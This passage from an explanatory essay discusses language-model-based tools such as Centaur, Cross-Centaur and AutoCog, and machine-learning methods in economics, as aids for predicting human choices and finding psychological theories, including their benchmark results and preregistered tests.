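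Binz and colleagues had made the more modest claim that Centaur was a step towards a unified theory. To show how it might help, they used data on how people choose between products rated by experts, and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and an existing psychological model did not. Such choices follow some pattern that the psychological model misses, which a researcher can try to identify. This is a sensible use of a flexible model, and it does not require Centaur to be a theory.

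Centaur has predicted later data with mixed success. In *Cross-Centaur*, Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) had 591 people each do several of 12 tasks. They compared Centaur with Qwen3-8B, a general language model with no special training on psychology experiments, and with their own model, also called Cross-Centaur, which they trained on other people's choices in the same tasks. In the table, a lower score means the model gave a higher probability to what people did.

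| Type of task | Qwen3-8B | Centaur | Cross-Centaur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning which option pays best | 0.928 | 0.861 | 0.812 |
| Weighing risks and delays | 1.031 | 1.069 | 0.987 |
| Judging categories and quantities | 0.838 | 0.856 | 0.817 |
| Sharing and cooperating | 1.053 | 1.043 | 1.009 |

Centaur's training clearly helped in the learning tasks, made little difference in the social ones, and seems to have slightly hurt performance in the other two. Cross-Centaur did best throughout, but it had already seen the tasks.

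Asano and colleagues found that Cross-Centaur could also use a person's choices in one task, such as a learning task, to predict what the same person would do in another, such as a task about sharing money. Its predictions depended on having the right person's choices, so something about how people behave in one task carries over to the next. Psychologists have rarely managed to predict behavior across tasks with parameters such as drift rates. But Cross-Centaur does not specify what carries over, so someone who wanted to use it for a thirteenth task would have to test whether it worked there.

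### Using flexible models to find theories

Economists had already used machine learning to improve a theory, much as Binz and colleagues suggest. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (Liang, 2025) describes a study of how people play a simple game for the first time. A standard model assumes that players expect their opponent to choose at random, so they pick the option with the highest average payoff. A machine-learning model predicted people's choices better. Liang and Fudenberg looked at the games where only the machine-learning model was right and saw that players were avoiding risky options.

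Researchers added a dislike of risk to the standard model, which then predicted as well as the machine-learning model. The revised model also predicted well in new games, including in a later study by other researchers. A person had to recognise the pattern that the machine-learning model had found, but the result was a rule that anyone could apply to another game.

The same two economists also trained a machine-learning algorithm to recognise games in which the standard model would predict badly. They used it to design new games of this kind and asked people to play them, and the model did predict their play badly. Experimenters tend to reuse familiar games, so a theory can pass many tests without being tested on a game that differs from earlier ones in an important way.

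Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, automated the whole process with AutoCog, a system that uses language models to run a cycle of experiments. AutoCog starts with two theories, each written as a short computer program, and designs an experiment for which they make different predictions. It recruits participants online, compares their choices with each program's predictions, and rewrites or replaces the weaker theory. It keeps a new theory only if the theory accounts for the data from all the experiments so far.

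Participants again chose between two products that experts had rated, and they could see each expert's reliability. Suppose the best expert, who is right 90% of the time, recommends one product, and three others, who are right 80%, 70% and 60% of the time, recommend the other. People who follow only the best expert choose the first product. People who count recommendations choose the second, and so do people who add up the reliabilities, since 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 is more than 0.9.

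After five cycles and ten experiments with 250 people in total, AutoCog produced a theory that includes all three strategies. It raises each reliability to a power that differs from person to person. With a power of 0, every expert counts equally. With a power of 1, the theory adds the reliabilities unchanged. With a power of 10, the best expert's weight is 0.35 and the other three experts' weights total 0.14, so the best expert decides.

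A theory that can imitate three others is more flexible than any of them. But AutoCog simulates each theory with parameter values from a set range, rather than values fitted to people's choices, and checks whether the simulated choices resemble the real ones. A theory that can produce too many different patterns of choices therefore tends to predict badly. Jagadish and colleagues also tested the theory on an older published experiment with 24 pairs of products, which AutoCog had not used. Its predictions of the share of people who would choose each product were typically off by about 19 percentage points, a modest improvement on the 23 points for the best of the older theories.

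In another run, the experts gave scores, such as 4 out of 5, instead of yes-or-no recommendations. AutoCog proposed that people care less about an extra point when the score is already high. Unlike any of the older theories, this implies that people should tend to choose a product that beats its rival 1 to 0 with one expert and loses 4 to 5 with an equally reliable one.

Jagadish and colleagues preregistered this and other predictions and tested them on new participants. People chose the product with the advantage at the low end 58% of the time, whereas a theory that just adds up scores predicts 50%. The researchers also predicted that raising all the scores by the same amount would weaken people's preferences. The share choosing the favoured product fell only from 77.4% to 74.5%, a difference that chance could fairly easily produce.

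The 58% result is a use-novel prediction from a theory that a language model developed without a researcher's involvement. However, the theory predicted only the direction of the effect, which Meehl considered a weak kind of test, and its central idea resembles the diminishing sensitivity that prospect theory already assumes for money. The theory can be applied to any new set of products and scores, but not to choices where nobody supplies ratings, such as whether to trust a stranger. A psychologist would have to start over for those.
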